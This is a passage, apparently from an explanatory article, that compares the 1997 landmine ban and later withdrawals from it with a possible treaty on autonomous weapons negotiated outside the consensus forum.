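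Landmines are a closer comparison, because armies considered them useful. When the consensus talks failed to produce a ban, Canada and other countries negotiated one outside those talks in 1997. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend their borders. The ban has prevented a great deal of harm, but countries that feel threatened have been the least willing to keep to it.

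The states that want rules on autonomous weapons could also negotiate a treaty outside the consensus forum, without waiting until 2028. Russia and the United States would probably refuse to join, and Ukraine would have little reason to join while its war with Russia lasts. The treaty would not bind the countries with the most experience of drone warfare, but it could still discourage dozens of others from building autonomous weapons.
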